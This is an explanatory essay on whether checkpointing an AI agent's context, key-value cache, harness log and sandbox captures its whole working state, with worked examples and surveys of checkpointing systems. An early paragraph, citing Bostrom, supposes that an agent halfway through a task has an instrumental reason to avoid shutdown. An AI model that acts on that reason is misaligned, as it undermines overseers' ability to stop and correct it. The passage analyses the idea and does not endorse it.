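# Whether saving a transformer agent's context saves its entire working state

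## What a running transformer agent consists of, and what "entire state" could mean

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that runs its commands. The program returns the result of each command to the model, which uses it to produce the next one. Most of these models are transformers, which are neural networks that take in a sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for words or pieces of words) and compute the probability that each token in their vocabulary comes next. Training sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them.

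Many people conclude that if the weights never change during a run, whatever the agent has worked out so far must be in the context (the tokens the model has processed), in intermediate results cached from those tokens, or in the state of the agent's tools. On this view, an operator who saves all three can stop the agent and restart it days later without losing anything. *Stateless*, Pocock's glossary entry for programmers, gives the core of the idea: a model re-reads a conversation instead of remembering it, because the program around it sends the whole transcript again with each request.

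Whether a saved record is complete matters partly for practical reasons, since long runs crash and idle machines cost money, and partly because it affects an agent's reasons to avoid shutdown. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with a future goal can often do more for that goal if it still exists, and so has an instrumental reason to keep existing even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom also noted that for software agents, which can make exact copies of themselves, the survival of any particular copy need not matter much. Similarly, an agent halfway through a job has a reason to keep running if stopping would destroy unsaved progress. If a complete record survives, that reason goes away, though others may remain, such as the delay or the chance that nobody resumes the run.

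Saving a model's weights does not save an agent's unfinished work. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its Claude models, but *Model weight preservation*, an essay on that commitment, points out that whatever a model acquires within a conversation would be in temporary activations or external memory, outside the weights.

### One turn of a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a web application that rejects 29 February as a date. Earlier in the session the agent started a development server in the background, and the application's tests talk to that server. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request of this kind, and Willison, in *How coding agents work*, gives a similar account of coding agents in general. The steps are roughly these:

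1. The harness, which is the program that calls the model and runs its tool calls, puts together a request. In Codex this holds general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, the current working directory, and finally the developer's message.
2. The provider's server arranges these pieces into one prompt, adds a system message of its own, and converts the text into tokens. (In Willison's example, "the cat sat on the " becomes six integers.)
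3. The server runs the tokens through the layers of the network, which is called a forward pass. Each layer computes temporary values, the activations, and the last one yields a probability for every possible next token. The server keeps some intermediate results in a key-value cache, so that it need not recompute them for each new token.
4. The sampler picks one token according to those probabilities, usually with the help of a random number. The token joins the end of the sequence, and the forward pass and the sampling repeat until the model has produced a whole message.
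5. If the message is a reply to the developer, the turn ends. Here it is a tool call, a command to run the date tests. The harness picks the command out of the model's output and runs it in a sandbox, the container or virtual machine that confines the agent's commands.
6. The test runner starts, sends requests to the development server, writes a log file and prints one failure. The harness appends the printed output to the earlier input and calls the model again, now with a longer prompt.

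A single turn can repeat this loop hundreds of times and can also affect systems outside the sandbox. Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool, and third-party tools have to enforce their own limits, so the same turn might edit a local file and close a ticket in a bug tracker on someone else's server. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for undoing agents' actions, divides an agent's environment into local state (files and running processes) and remote state (whatever external services hold).

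The model's own part in all this fits on one line. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $h_t$ for the first $t$ tokens. Then

$$x_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t\,x_{t+1},$$

which is to say that the sampler draws the next token from probabilities that depend only on the weights and the tokens so far, and the new token then becomes part of the history. The tokens of a tool result join $h$ too, but nobody draws them from $p_\theta$. They come from the sandbox or from a remote service, and the formula leaves open what those will return.

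Here is everything that moves during the turn, together with the one thing that doesn't:

| Part | What happens to it during the turn |
|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing |
| Activations | The server computes new ones for each token and discards most of them |
| Key-value cache | It gains entries with each token; the server may drop it between requests |
| Sampler | Its random-number generator moves on as it picks tokens |
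| Tokens processed | They grow with the model's output and with each tool result |
| Messages the harness holds | The harness adds tool calls, results and replies |
| Harness | Pending calls, permissions and counters change |
| Sandbox | Files, processes, memory, open connections and the clock change |
| Remote services and people | Some change because of the agent, others on their own |

The instructions and tool definitions usually stay the same too, but this isn't guaranteed. Bolin mentions that an outside tool server can change its list of tools mid-conversation, and that when a user changes the agent's permissions or working directory, Codex appends a message about the change.

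### The token record and the transcript

The table has separate rows for the tokens processed and the messages the harness holds, which are easily confused because both can be called "context". The *token record* is the exact sequence of tokens the model has processed, including any that the operator cannot see. The *transcript* is the set of messages and tool results that the operator holds and can save.

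In a commercial service, the text a customer can see normally differs from the token stream the model processes. *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem*, an essay by a programmer who works with such services, lists some of the hidden additions: markers for who is speaking, tool definitions in the provider's private format, and sometimes search results. Reasoning models also generate long stretches of working text before they answer. Some providers withhold that text and return an encrypted block, which the customer has to send back for the conversation to continue. Codex's saved history, for example, can contain a readable summary of the model's reasoning next to an encrypted block that only OpenAI's server can decrypt.

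The software that runs an agent also rewrites its history. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes an agent as a function that takes a message and a history and returns a response and an updated history, which the software feeds back in on the next call. When the history grows too long for the model, supervising software replaces it with something shorter, often a summary, in a process programmers call compaction. An operator who has kept all the old messages then has a longer transcript than the model will process next.

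Someone who runs an open-weights model on their own hardware can skip most of this and save the token record itself. A customer of a closed service saves a transcript and relies on the provider to rebuild the same tokens from it.

### What counts as state

MIT's *Topic 5 addendum* (2010), a set of lecture slides on aerospace control, defines a system's state at a given time as the information that, together with the inputs from then on, uniquely predicts the output at every later time. One example in the slides is an accumulator, a device that adds up all the numbers it has ever received. Its running total is a state because it is enough to predict later outputs from future inputs, without the full list of past numbers.

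The choice of state isn't unique, as the slides also point out. The total plus ten would work as well as the total. So a checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of chosen parts of the state, can omit a part without losing information if that part can be derived from what the checkpoint contains. Whether this applies to the key-value cache depends on how servers compute it.

The definition depends on where one draws the line between the system and its inputs, and an agent allows several choices. If the system is only the model and the sampler, the output of the test run is an input, just like the developer's next message, and the files on disk are not part of the state. If the system also includes the harness and the sandbox, the test output arises inside it, so the files and the background server are part of the state. A still wider boundary would also include the remote bug tracker, which the operator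 has no copy of.

The dispute is partly about words, but an operator who classifies the test results as "inputs" still has to get those inputs from somewhere after a restart. If the files are gone, the inputs will be different.

In practice a checkpoint covers some parts of the agent and not others. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security study of agents that operators roll back to an earlier point, calls the set of parts that a checkpoint restores its recovery boundary. The timing of a checkpoint also matters, because a command that is still running when somebody stops the agent is awkward to save. It resembles the pure time delay in the MIT slides, whose state is everything that has gone in and not yet come out. Designers often avoid this problem by saving only between actions. The system in *TenonAgent* (2026) shuts down idle sandboxes to free memory, but only when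 the last command and all its child processes have ended and later actions don't rely on a background process. It would leave the date-repair agent's sandbox running because of the development server.

### Three standards of completeness

Taken literally, the engineers' definition is strict because the state has to predict the output *uniquely*. For an agent, this means exact continuation, where the resumed run must produce the same tokens as the uninterrupted run would have. If the uninterrupted run would have named its new helper function `is_leap_year`, the resumed run must choose that name too. With random sampling, the checkpoint must at least include the position of the random-number generator.

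That is a lot to demand of a process with dice in it. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, a mathematical paper on prediction, offer a notion better suited to random processes. They treat two histories as equivalent if and only if both give the same probabilities to all possible futures, and they call each class of equivalent histories a causal state. Anyone who knows the causal state, they proved, gains nothing for prediction from further facts about the past. Carried over to a stopped agent, this becomes same-distribution continuation:

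$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{resumed run}) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{uninterrupted run}).$$

The resumed run may take another path, so long as every path is as likely as it was before.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also describe the classes as forming in stages. The coarsest grouping puts together histories that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Finer groupings require the same prediction for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. The difference between early and late stages matters for agents. With the token record intact, a resumed run could match the uninterrupted one for the next fifty tokens and diverge only when a tool returns something different, so a test right after the restart would not detect the problem.

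The remaining standard, task recovery, requires only that the resumed run finish the task as well as an uninterrupted one. It is probably what most operators care about. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, comes close to this standard. The testers return the run to the point just after a mistake, check the environment against recorded values, and let the agent and a simulated user continue without trying to retrace the old run. *Business Arena* (2026), which tests agents on running a business in a simulated marketplace, mixes the standards. Its services may restart without an exact restoration of their processes, but each resumed branch must get back the marketplace, the workspace and the exact context that the model would have had for its next request.

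A checkpoint can pass one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a checkpoint of the date-repair agent, taken just after the failing test, captures everything, including the running server, except the position of the random-number generator. Suppose also that nothing outside changes before the agent resumes. The resumed agent may choose another function name or edit the files in another order, so exact continuation fails. The other two standards hold because the probabilities are unchanged.

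If the save includes only the token record and the files, and not the background server, the agent edits the parser, reruns the tests and gets a connection error that the uninterrupted run would almost certainly not have met. That breaks same-distribution continuation. But if the agent then restarts the server with one command and finishes the repair a minute late, most people would say the task has recovered.

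Exact continuation can also hold when the task fails, even though it looks like the stricter standard. Suppose we stop the agent later, when it has fixed the parser, the tests have passed and only the closing message remains. We save the token record and the position of the random-number generator but not the files, then resume on a fresh copy of the original repository. The agent can produce the same closing message, token for token, while the application still rejects 29 February. (Strictly speaking, same-distribution continuation fails too, because the agent might have run the tests again, which would now expose the missing edit.) Exact continuation compares only tokens, and as Bolin remarks, the main output of a coding agent is often the code it leaves on the machine.

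### Three views of what the state includes

One view is that the token record is the agent's whole state, because the model computes everything else it needs from those tokens and its fixed weights. Willison's and Pocock's descriptions of a stateless model support this view. A second view is that the state also includes the computer the agent works on, with its files, memory and running processes. Allam (2025), a co-founder of Trigger.dev, which sells infrastructure for agents, put this view forward in *Two Roads to Durable Agents*. Wu and colleagues provide the basis for a third view, that no snapshot is complete, because the agent depends on an outside world that keeps changing and that no checkpoint of the agent restores.

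## The view that the token record is the whole state

This view starts from the formula $x_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t)$, which has no input for memory from the previous call. The pseudocode for a GPT-style model in Phuong and Hutter's *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) has no such input either. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats the token sequence as the state of a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state.

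But a server running an agent also holds a key-value cache between tokens, which can take up tens of gigabytes. So the case that the token record is the whole state depends on showing that the tokens and the weights determine everything in the cache.

### Why the cache follows from the tokens

A transformer is a stack of layers, and at each position in the text it carries a vector up through the stack. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Write $r_t^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position $t$ after $\ell$ layers. Before the first layer it is just a learned vector for the token plus another for the position:

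$$r_t^{(0)} = E[x_t] + P[t].$$

(Many newer models bring in the position later, by rotating some of the vectors. The rotation depends only on $t$, so the argument is the same.)

Each layer multiplies this vector by fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Leaving out a normalisation step, which also works on one position at a time,

$$q_t^{(\ell)} = W_Q^{(\ell)} r_t^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad k_t^{(\ell)} = W_K^{(\ell)} r_t^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad v_t^{(\ell)} = W_V^{(\ell)} r_t^{(\ell-1)}.$$

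The keys and values are what the server puts in the cache. The layer then compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at positions up to $t$, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values:

$$a_t^{(\ell)} = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j^{(\ell)}, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t^{(\ell)} \cdot k_j^{(\ell)}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u=1}^{t} \exp(q_t^{(\ell)} \cdot k_u^{(\ell)}/\sqrt{d})}.$$

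Both sums stop at $t$ because of the causal mask, which prevents the model from using the next token as input while it is trained to predict that token. Finally, the layer combines $a_t^{(\ell)}$ with $r_t^{(\ell-1)}$, using more fixed weights, to give $r_t^{(\ell)}$.

Now suppose that at some layer the vector at every position $j$ depends only on the weights and the first $j$ tokens. Then so do the keys and values that the next layer computes from it. The average at position $t$ uses only positions up to $t$, so it depends only on the first $t$ tokens, and so does the vector that comes out of the layer. The supposition holds before the first layer, since $r_t^{(0)}$ depends on a single token and its position. It therefore holds all the way up, and with $h_t$ for the first $t$ tokens, as before,

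$$\bigl(k_t^{(\ell)}, v_t^{(\ell)}\bigr) = g_\ell(\theta, h_t) \quad \text{for every layer } \ell \text{ and position } t.$$

An operator who deletes the cache but keeps the tokens loses only time. When the run resumes, the server rebuilds the cache by passing the saved tokens through the network once. It doesn't need to sample them again, because the saved tokens already record the results of all past random draws.

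The causal mask also makes it useful to cache keys and values. The server computed the keys and values for "29 February" in the developer's message to the date-repair agent when it first processed those tokens, and nothing the agent did afterwards could change them. In a model such as BERT, where every position attends to the text on both sides, adding a token at the end would change the keys and values for all the earlier tokens.

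Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, gave a derivation of this kind and tested it on six open models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. They generated thirty tokens with the cache, then again without it, reprocessing the entire sequence for every new token. They always chose the most probable token to eliminate chance. Each model produced the same thirty tokens both ways, and working without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. This was a short test on small models, and *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that rounding in 16-bit arithmetic does cause cached and uncached runs to diverge.

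In another experiment, the researchers gave a model the question "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced its residual vectors at an intermediate layer with those from "What is the capital of Australia?" The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose. Any information about the French question kept elsewhere should have affected the output probabilities, but these exactly matched the probabilities for the Australian question.

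Recomputing keys and values from the tokens works if it follows the model's own rules about which positions can attend to which. In Gemma 3-4B, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. When Qasim and colleagues rebuilt the keys and values for these layers with a simple shortcut that ignored the windows, the model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. The shortcut seems to have caused the drop, since Gemma was also one of the six models that matched when the whole sequence was processed from scratch.

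Some newer models don't keep an entry for every token at every layer. According to *Minima-KV* (2026), three out of every four layers in Qwen3.6-27B instead keep a fixed-size running state that each new token updates. This state starts from a fixed value, and each update depends only on the previous state and the current token's vector, so after $t$ tokens the state is a function of $\theta$ and $h_t$, like an ordinary cache. A running state is harder to return to an earlier point, because a server can delete later entries from an ordinary cache but can't subtract an update from a running state. An operator with the token record can still rebuild either kind of state at any earlier point.

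### How large the two records are

The cache holds a key and a value for every layer and every key-value head (a head is one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel). For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2-byte numbers, which are the dimensions of Llama-3-70B, each token takes

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes},$$

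where the first 2 counts the key and the value. After 100,000 tokens that comes to about 33 GB. The tokens themselves are just integers, and at 4 bytes each they take 400 kB. The cache is about 82,000 times as large as the record that determines it.

The size of a cache depends mostly on the model's design, so a 33 GB cache doesn't necessarily contain anything that the 400 kB token record lacks. At 128,000 tokens, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), Llama-2-13B needs 104.9 GB, while DeepSeek-V2, which stores one compressed vector per layer in place of separate keys and values, needs 8.8 GB. This difference doesn't mean that an agent running on Llama-2-13B has done twelve times as much work.

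For an operator, then, choosing between the two records means using either more storage or more computing time. Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, consider a personal assistant that would keep the cache of every past conversation. At 30,000 tokens a day, they estimate that the caches would take between 0.34 and 3.6 TB a year for each user, depending on the model, while the plain text would take about 49 MB. Their design treats the text as the "memory of record" and the cache as a way to avoid rereading it. If the system deletes a cache, or a new model makes it useless, the assistant goes back to the text.

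### Unspoken plans

Someone halfway through a sentence usually knows roughly how it will continue, and a list of the words spoken so far would not include that knowledge. If a model also prepares words before it produces them, it may seem that a token record must leave out its plans.

Models sometimes prepare words in advance. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found features (directions in the activations that stand for a concept) for the rhyming word before the model had written the second line. When they altered those features, both the last word and the words leading up to it changed.

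Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same kind of planning in five open Qwen-3 models, using simpler sentences. One begins "Someone who handles financial records is", and the model must choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant". Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where it was right. In that model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" more likely. However, even the larger Qwen models seldom planned far ahead on couplets.

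Suppose the operator stops the model right after "is" and discards every activation. The "accountant" features are part of the residual stream at that position, so by the derivation above they depend only on the weights and the tokens up to "is". When the server processes those tokens again, the same features reappear at the same position and again make "an" more likely. Later positions can still use the plan through the cache, because reprocessing the tokens also rebuilds the cache.

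This works because the network itself is deterministic. A human poet might settle on "rabbit" on a whim without writing it down, but the only random step in the agent described here is sampling, and the sampled token goes into the record. Two runs with the same weights and the same tokens therefore have the same plans, if they have any.

Researchers disagree about how much of this preparation is for the future. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. Under "pre-caching", the model computes features that are useless for the current token because they will help with later ones. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the current token also happen to help with later ones. The paper's experiments favoured breadcrumbs for small models, with more pre-caching in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token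 Predictors* (2026) adds evidence for breadcrumbs from tests on the open model Gemma 2. This disagreement doesn't matter for a saved agent, because both hypotheses are about activations that the server can recompute from the same tokens.

A person still can't read the plan from the saved tokens, because they don't show which features were active. A different model given the same tokens might have prepared a different word, since the tokens determine the plan only together with the model's weights.

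### From the activations back to the tokens

Tokens determine activations, and activations almost always determine tokens too. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a GPT-style model with randomly chosen starting weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps, it is true with probability one that all distinct prompts up to the maximum length have distinct vectors at their last position. The result is not obvious, because normalisation discards a vector's overall scale and attention takes averages, so one might expect two different prompts to sometimes produce exactly the same internal state.

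The proof takes any two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ and considers the squared distance between their last-position vectors as a function of the weights:

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

The parts of a transformer are polynomials, exponentials, reciprocal square roots and similarly smooth functions, so $D$ is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts differ in their last token, they switch off the layers so that only that token's vector is left. If the prompts differ earlier, they set one attention head so that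 the last position attends almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ.

Random starting weights therefore avoid a collision for this pair, and because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, they avoid one for every pair at once. Training could in principle push the weights onto the thin set, but the proof shows that a gradient step can only stretch and bend the space of weights, not flatten a region with positive volume into a set with none.

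To check the theorem on real models, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts in six models, around 5 billion pairs in all. They counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. The smallest distance in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.620. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting vectors in two small models. They again found no collisions, among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

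They also turned the result into an algorithm, SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from the vectors at all of its positions in one layer. Starting at the first position, it tries tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, this takes at most $T|V|$ trials, and usually far fewer, because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of twenty tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with more than an hour when trying tokens in random order.

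Others have since also recovered prompts from GPT-2's hidden states. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the published SIPIT code on 100 ten-token prompts and recovered all of them exactly. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts with a different method, and regards any stored activation as effectively a lossless copy of the user's input.

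The theorem is about real numbers, but computers use numbers with finite precision. Quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to a few bits, isn't an analytic function, so the proof doesn't cover it. In practice, whether collisions occur depends largely on which numbers are rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit *weights*. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found none at full precision or with 8-bit *activations*, but found a small number with 4-bit activations, mostly in the deeper layers. It is also possible to create a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens in the vocabulary identical vectors.

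By a rough count, the last-position result can't hold exactly for long contexts on any real machine. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries up to about 17 bits, so distinguishing all possible prompts of 100,000 tokens takes about 1.7 million bits. A vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers has only 131,072 bits. Some of those prompts must therefore share a last-position vector, even if nobody ever finds such a pair.

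The token-record view doesn't depend on the converse, because a resumed run only has to compute activations from tokens, which would work even if collisions were common. The converse adds that someone who has lost the tokens but kept the activations can often recover the tokens, so saving the full cache is mostly a slower and bulkier way of saving the text. The theorem also doesn't show that every token in the record matters. Two prompts that differ by a stray space in a log file have different vectors but may still lead to practically the same predictions. In Shalizi and Crutchfield's terms, a causal state might then require less than the full token record.

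### A harness that can crash

Engineers have built services on the idea that an agent's progress can be stored in a log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from April 2026, describes the design of a service that runs agents for the company's customers. In the first version, the harness, sandbox and session record shared one container, so the session was lost if the container failed.

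Anthropic then separated them. It made the session an append-only log, which the software can add to but not rewrite, and moved it outside both the harness and the sandbox. The harness writes each event to this log as it happens. When a harness crashes, the service starts a new one, which fetches the log and continues from the last event. According to Anthropic, nothing in the harness needs to survive a crash. Pocock's description of the model as stateless therefore also applies to the harness.

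In the date-repair example, suppose the harness crashes just after it logs the failing test result. A replacement harness reads the log, assembles the prompt and sends it to the model's server. The server rebuilds any part of the cache it no longer has, and the agent goes on to look at the date parser as if the crash had not happened.

Anthropic's June 2026 post *The evolution of agentic surfaces* makes the broader claim that "a whole run can be reconstructed from its session at any point". This is plausible if it means reconstructing what happened, because the log contains every model call, tool call and result. The word has that sense elsewhere in the post, in a question about whether a developer can "reconstruct every step" an agent took. Reconstructing those steps is different from rebuilding the computer on which the agent took them.

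Anthropic's account of a lost sandbox supports this. If the container dies, the harness reports the failure to Claude as a tool-call error. If Claude retries, the service can set up a new container from a standard recipe, which might include cloning the code repository again. Anthropic doesn't claim in its April post that the new container has the old one's unsaved files or running programs. A defender of the token-record view can reply that the model's own state survived intact, since the error message is just another input and the agent can work out how to respond. That reply is fair if the question is about the model. But Anthropic also saves a checkpoint of the container when a session goes idle so that the agent can pick up where it paused, which would be unnecessary if the log were enough to resume the work.

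The log isn't quite a token record either. Anthropic stresses that the session is not the model's context window, because the harness may select, trim or summarise events before the model receives them. To continue from the same context, a new harness has to make the same selections as the old one.

### What the argument needs

Kfir and Kfir list the conditions under which restoring a saved cache and adding a question is mathematically equivalent to processing the whole text from scratch. Nearly the same conditions apply to rebuilding a cache from saved tokens.

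The weights must be the ones that produced the record, and those may become unavailable if the provider updates or retires the model. The rest of the model's setup must also be the same, including how it encodes positions and which positions can attend to which.

The tokens must also be exactly the same, including any that the operator can't see. Every cache entry depends on all the tokens up to its position, so changing one token in the opening instructions can alter the entries for every token after it. The effect on the agent's behaviour may be small, but the rebuilt state is no longer guaranteed to match the original.

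The equations also treat addition as exact, but hardware rounds the results, and the order in which it adds numbers can vary between runs.

Finally, the stop has to fall between tokens. A server that fails during a forward pass loses some activations, but it can rerun the pass from the saved tokens and get the same probabilities. The risk comes after the sampler has picked a token but before anything has recorded it. A resumed run then picks again and may get a different token. This preserves same-distribution continuation as long as nothing has acted on the lost token. But if that token completed a command, and the harness sent the command to the sandbox before saving the token, the resumed agent may issue a different command on a machine where the first one has already run.

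## The view that the state includes the agent's computer

Undoing a step is easy for an agent that only reads and writes text, because the software just deletes the latest messages. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't work for agents that run commands such as `rm` and `pip install`. Editing the history doesn't bring back a deleted file or remove an installed package. Builders of sandboxes therefore count the computer the agent works on as part of its state.

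DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, gives an example of how much state can build up on an agent's computer. An agent debugging a web application might have copied the code, installed libraries, started two servers, logged in to a test service, reproduced the bug in a browser and left a terminal open with logs. Later commands in the terminal may depend on the current directory, variables the agent has set and jobs running in the background.

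The context mentions these things only in part, because it contains the commands and what they printed but not everything they did. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60.4% of tool calls were shell commands in recorded agent runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks. A command that runs a Python script looks the same in the context whether the script edits files, starts a server or only prints a number. The wording of a shell command also seldom shows its effects. Of 12,483 shell commands, 5.3% contained the symbol for redirecting input or output and 1.0% explicitly started a background job.

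### A Python session and a server

Suppose someone asks an agent why a city's buses are running later than last year. The agent opens a Python session that stays open between commands, reads a 400 MB file of bus trips, and keeps a random sample of 200,000 rows in a variable called `trips`. It then starts a small server in the background to display charts. The context now contains the code, the number of rows, and the server's address. The operator then stops the agent.

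If the operator saved only the token record and resumes on a fresh machine, the agent's next command, which averages `trips` by route, fails because `trips` is undefined. If the operator also saved the files, the 400 MB file is back, but `trips` is still undefined and the server isn't running. If the operator saved the memory and running processes as well, the command works.

*Filesystem-only snapshots*, a documentation page from E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes, includes a short program that shows what happens when a sandbox's files are saved but its memory is not. The program writes a file, starts a background process, and then pauses and resumes the sandbox. The file is still there afterward, but the process is gone.

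A defender of the token-record view could try the argument that worked for the key-value cache. The record contains every command, so perhaps the state of the machine follows from the commands, as the cache follows from the tokens. Write $m_t$ for the machine's state after $t$ commands and $a_t$ for the $t$-th command. Then

$$m_t = F(m_{t-1}, a_t, \xi_t),$$

where $\xi_t$ stands for everything else that affected the result, such as random numbers, the clock, replies from the network and the order in which programs happened to run. If the record contained every $\xi_t$, the starting machine and the commands would determine $m_t$.

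Token sampling is also random, but the sampled tokens go into the record. The machine's $\xi_t$ enters the record only if a command prints it. If the bus agent reruns its loading code, it will probably get a different 200,000 rows with slightly different averages, but the printed row count will be the same.

### Three levels of saving

In a security study, Wu and colleagues examined twelve checkpointing systems and sorted them into three levels. Framework checkpoints save what the agent's own software tracks, such as messages, intermediate results and the next steps. Workspace checkpoints save project files. Checkpoints at the third level save running programs and their memory, often with the whole virtual machine.

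LangChain's *Checkpointers* and CrewAI's documentation describe how LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save framework state. The coding agents Cline and Claude Code and the general-purpose agent Hermes save workspace files. Their makers explain how in Cline's *Checkpoints*, Anthropic's Claude Code documentation and Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*. E2B, DeltaBox and CRIU, a Linux tool that saves running processes, work at the third level.

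| Level | System | What it saves | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, steps due next | After each step of a workflow | Files, running programs |
| Framework | CrewAI | Settings, agents' memory, task progress and outputs | By default, after each finished task | Files, running programs, some of the developer's own functions |
| Workspace | Cline | All project files | After each tool use | Running programs, files outside the project |
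| Workspace | Claude Code | Files changed with its own editing tools | Before each user prompt | Files changed by shell commands, running programs |
| Workspace | Hermes | Project files of up to 10 MB each | If switched on, before file edits and commands it recognises as destructive | Larger files, some package folders, running programs |
| Machine | E2B | Disk, memory, running programs | On request, or at a timeout if the customer chooses | Connections to clients outside |
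| Machine | CRIU | Processes with their memory, open files and pipes | On request | The contents of the disk |
| Machine | DeltaBox | The agent's processes and the files of its task repository | Between actions | The operating system's kernel, files outside the repository |

Framework checkpoints can miss even part of the agent's own software state. LangGraph has a mode that saves nothing until the workflow exits, so a crash halfway through loses all the intermediate state. CrewAI doesn't save guardrails (checks on an agent's output) if the developer wrote them as code. It warns about this when it writes the checkpoint, but the resumed agents run without those checks.

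Workspace checkpoints mainly let a user undo an agent's edits. If the bus agent's Python session saved a chart to disk, Claude Code wouldn't track that file, because its own editing tools didn't create it. Hermes would skip the 400 MB data file, and it excludes `.venv`, a folder where Python projects often keep installed packages. These limits make sense for reversing a bad edit on an otherwise intact computer, but they make the checkpoints a poor basis for rebuilding a lost machine.

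A full snapshot from E2B restores running programs and loaded variables, and E2B promises in *Sandbox persistence* to keep a paused sandbox indefinitely. However, even if a customer has asked for automatic full snapshots, E2B may save only the disk. This happens when the host computer is still finishing the sandbox's previous snapshot and E2B has retried for about two minutes. The sandbox then reboots when it is next resumed, and `trips` is lost. E2B says this never happens under normal conditions.

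Saving more of the machine doesn't always help if something important is still missing. DAPLab ran the same search algorithm on Terminal-Bench with several ways of saving the sandbox. A version that saved files and process memory did worse than one that saved only files. DAPLab's explanation is that its checkpoints took longer, and that the agent got confused because its terminal session didn't survive. An interactive shell is attached to a terminal device, so restoring the shell process without that device isn't enough. (DAPLab's own system, Waypoint, which also restores the terminal, did best.)

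### How a full snapshot works

The details differ between systems, but a full snapshot of the bus agent's sandbox goes roughly like this:

1. The software waits until the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model's next reply, so that no command is halfway through writing a file.
2. It pauses the running programs. CRIU starts from one process, finds its threads and child processes, and stops each of them. Software that manages virtual machines can pause the whole machine instead.
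3. It saves memory and processor state. The memory includes `trips`, and the processor state includes which instruction each program would have executed next. Firecracker, the virtual-machine software that E2B uses, writes the memory to one file and the state of the emulated hardware to another.
4. It freezes the disk. DeltaBox treats the disk as a stack of layers in which only the top one accepts changes. To freeze it, DeltaBox makes the top layer read-only and puts an empty layer above it. If a program later edits an old file, the new version goes into the new layer and the old version stays where it was.
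5. The programs continue, or the operator shuts the machine down.
6. To resume, the software puts back the saved disk layers, loads the memory and processor state, and lets the programs continue from their next instructions. The Python session still has `trips` and the server is still running, though clients outside have to reconnect.

DeltaBox speeds up step 3 with `fork`, which creates a copy of a process that shares the original's memory until one of them changes it. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox forks the agent's process and freezes the copy. To go back, it forks the frozen copy, which is very fast because hardly any memory has to be copied. It also writes a conventional CRIU image to disk in the background, in case it has to discard the frozen copy to free memory.

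The shortcut only works for a process with a single thread and no living children, since `fork` doesn't copy other threads or processes. If the bus agent's server is a child of its process, DeltaBox has to restore from the CRIU image.

### Why files and memory must match

Suppose the bus agent's Python session is adding results to a file, one row at a time, and keeping a count of the rows in memory. The software saves the memory when the count is 500, the session writes row 501, and then the software saves the disk. When the agent resumes, the file has 501 rows but the count is 500, so the session writes row 501 again. If the software saves the disk first and the session writes row 501 before the memory is saved, the restored count is 501 but the file has only 500 rows, and the session never writes row 501 to it.

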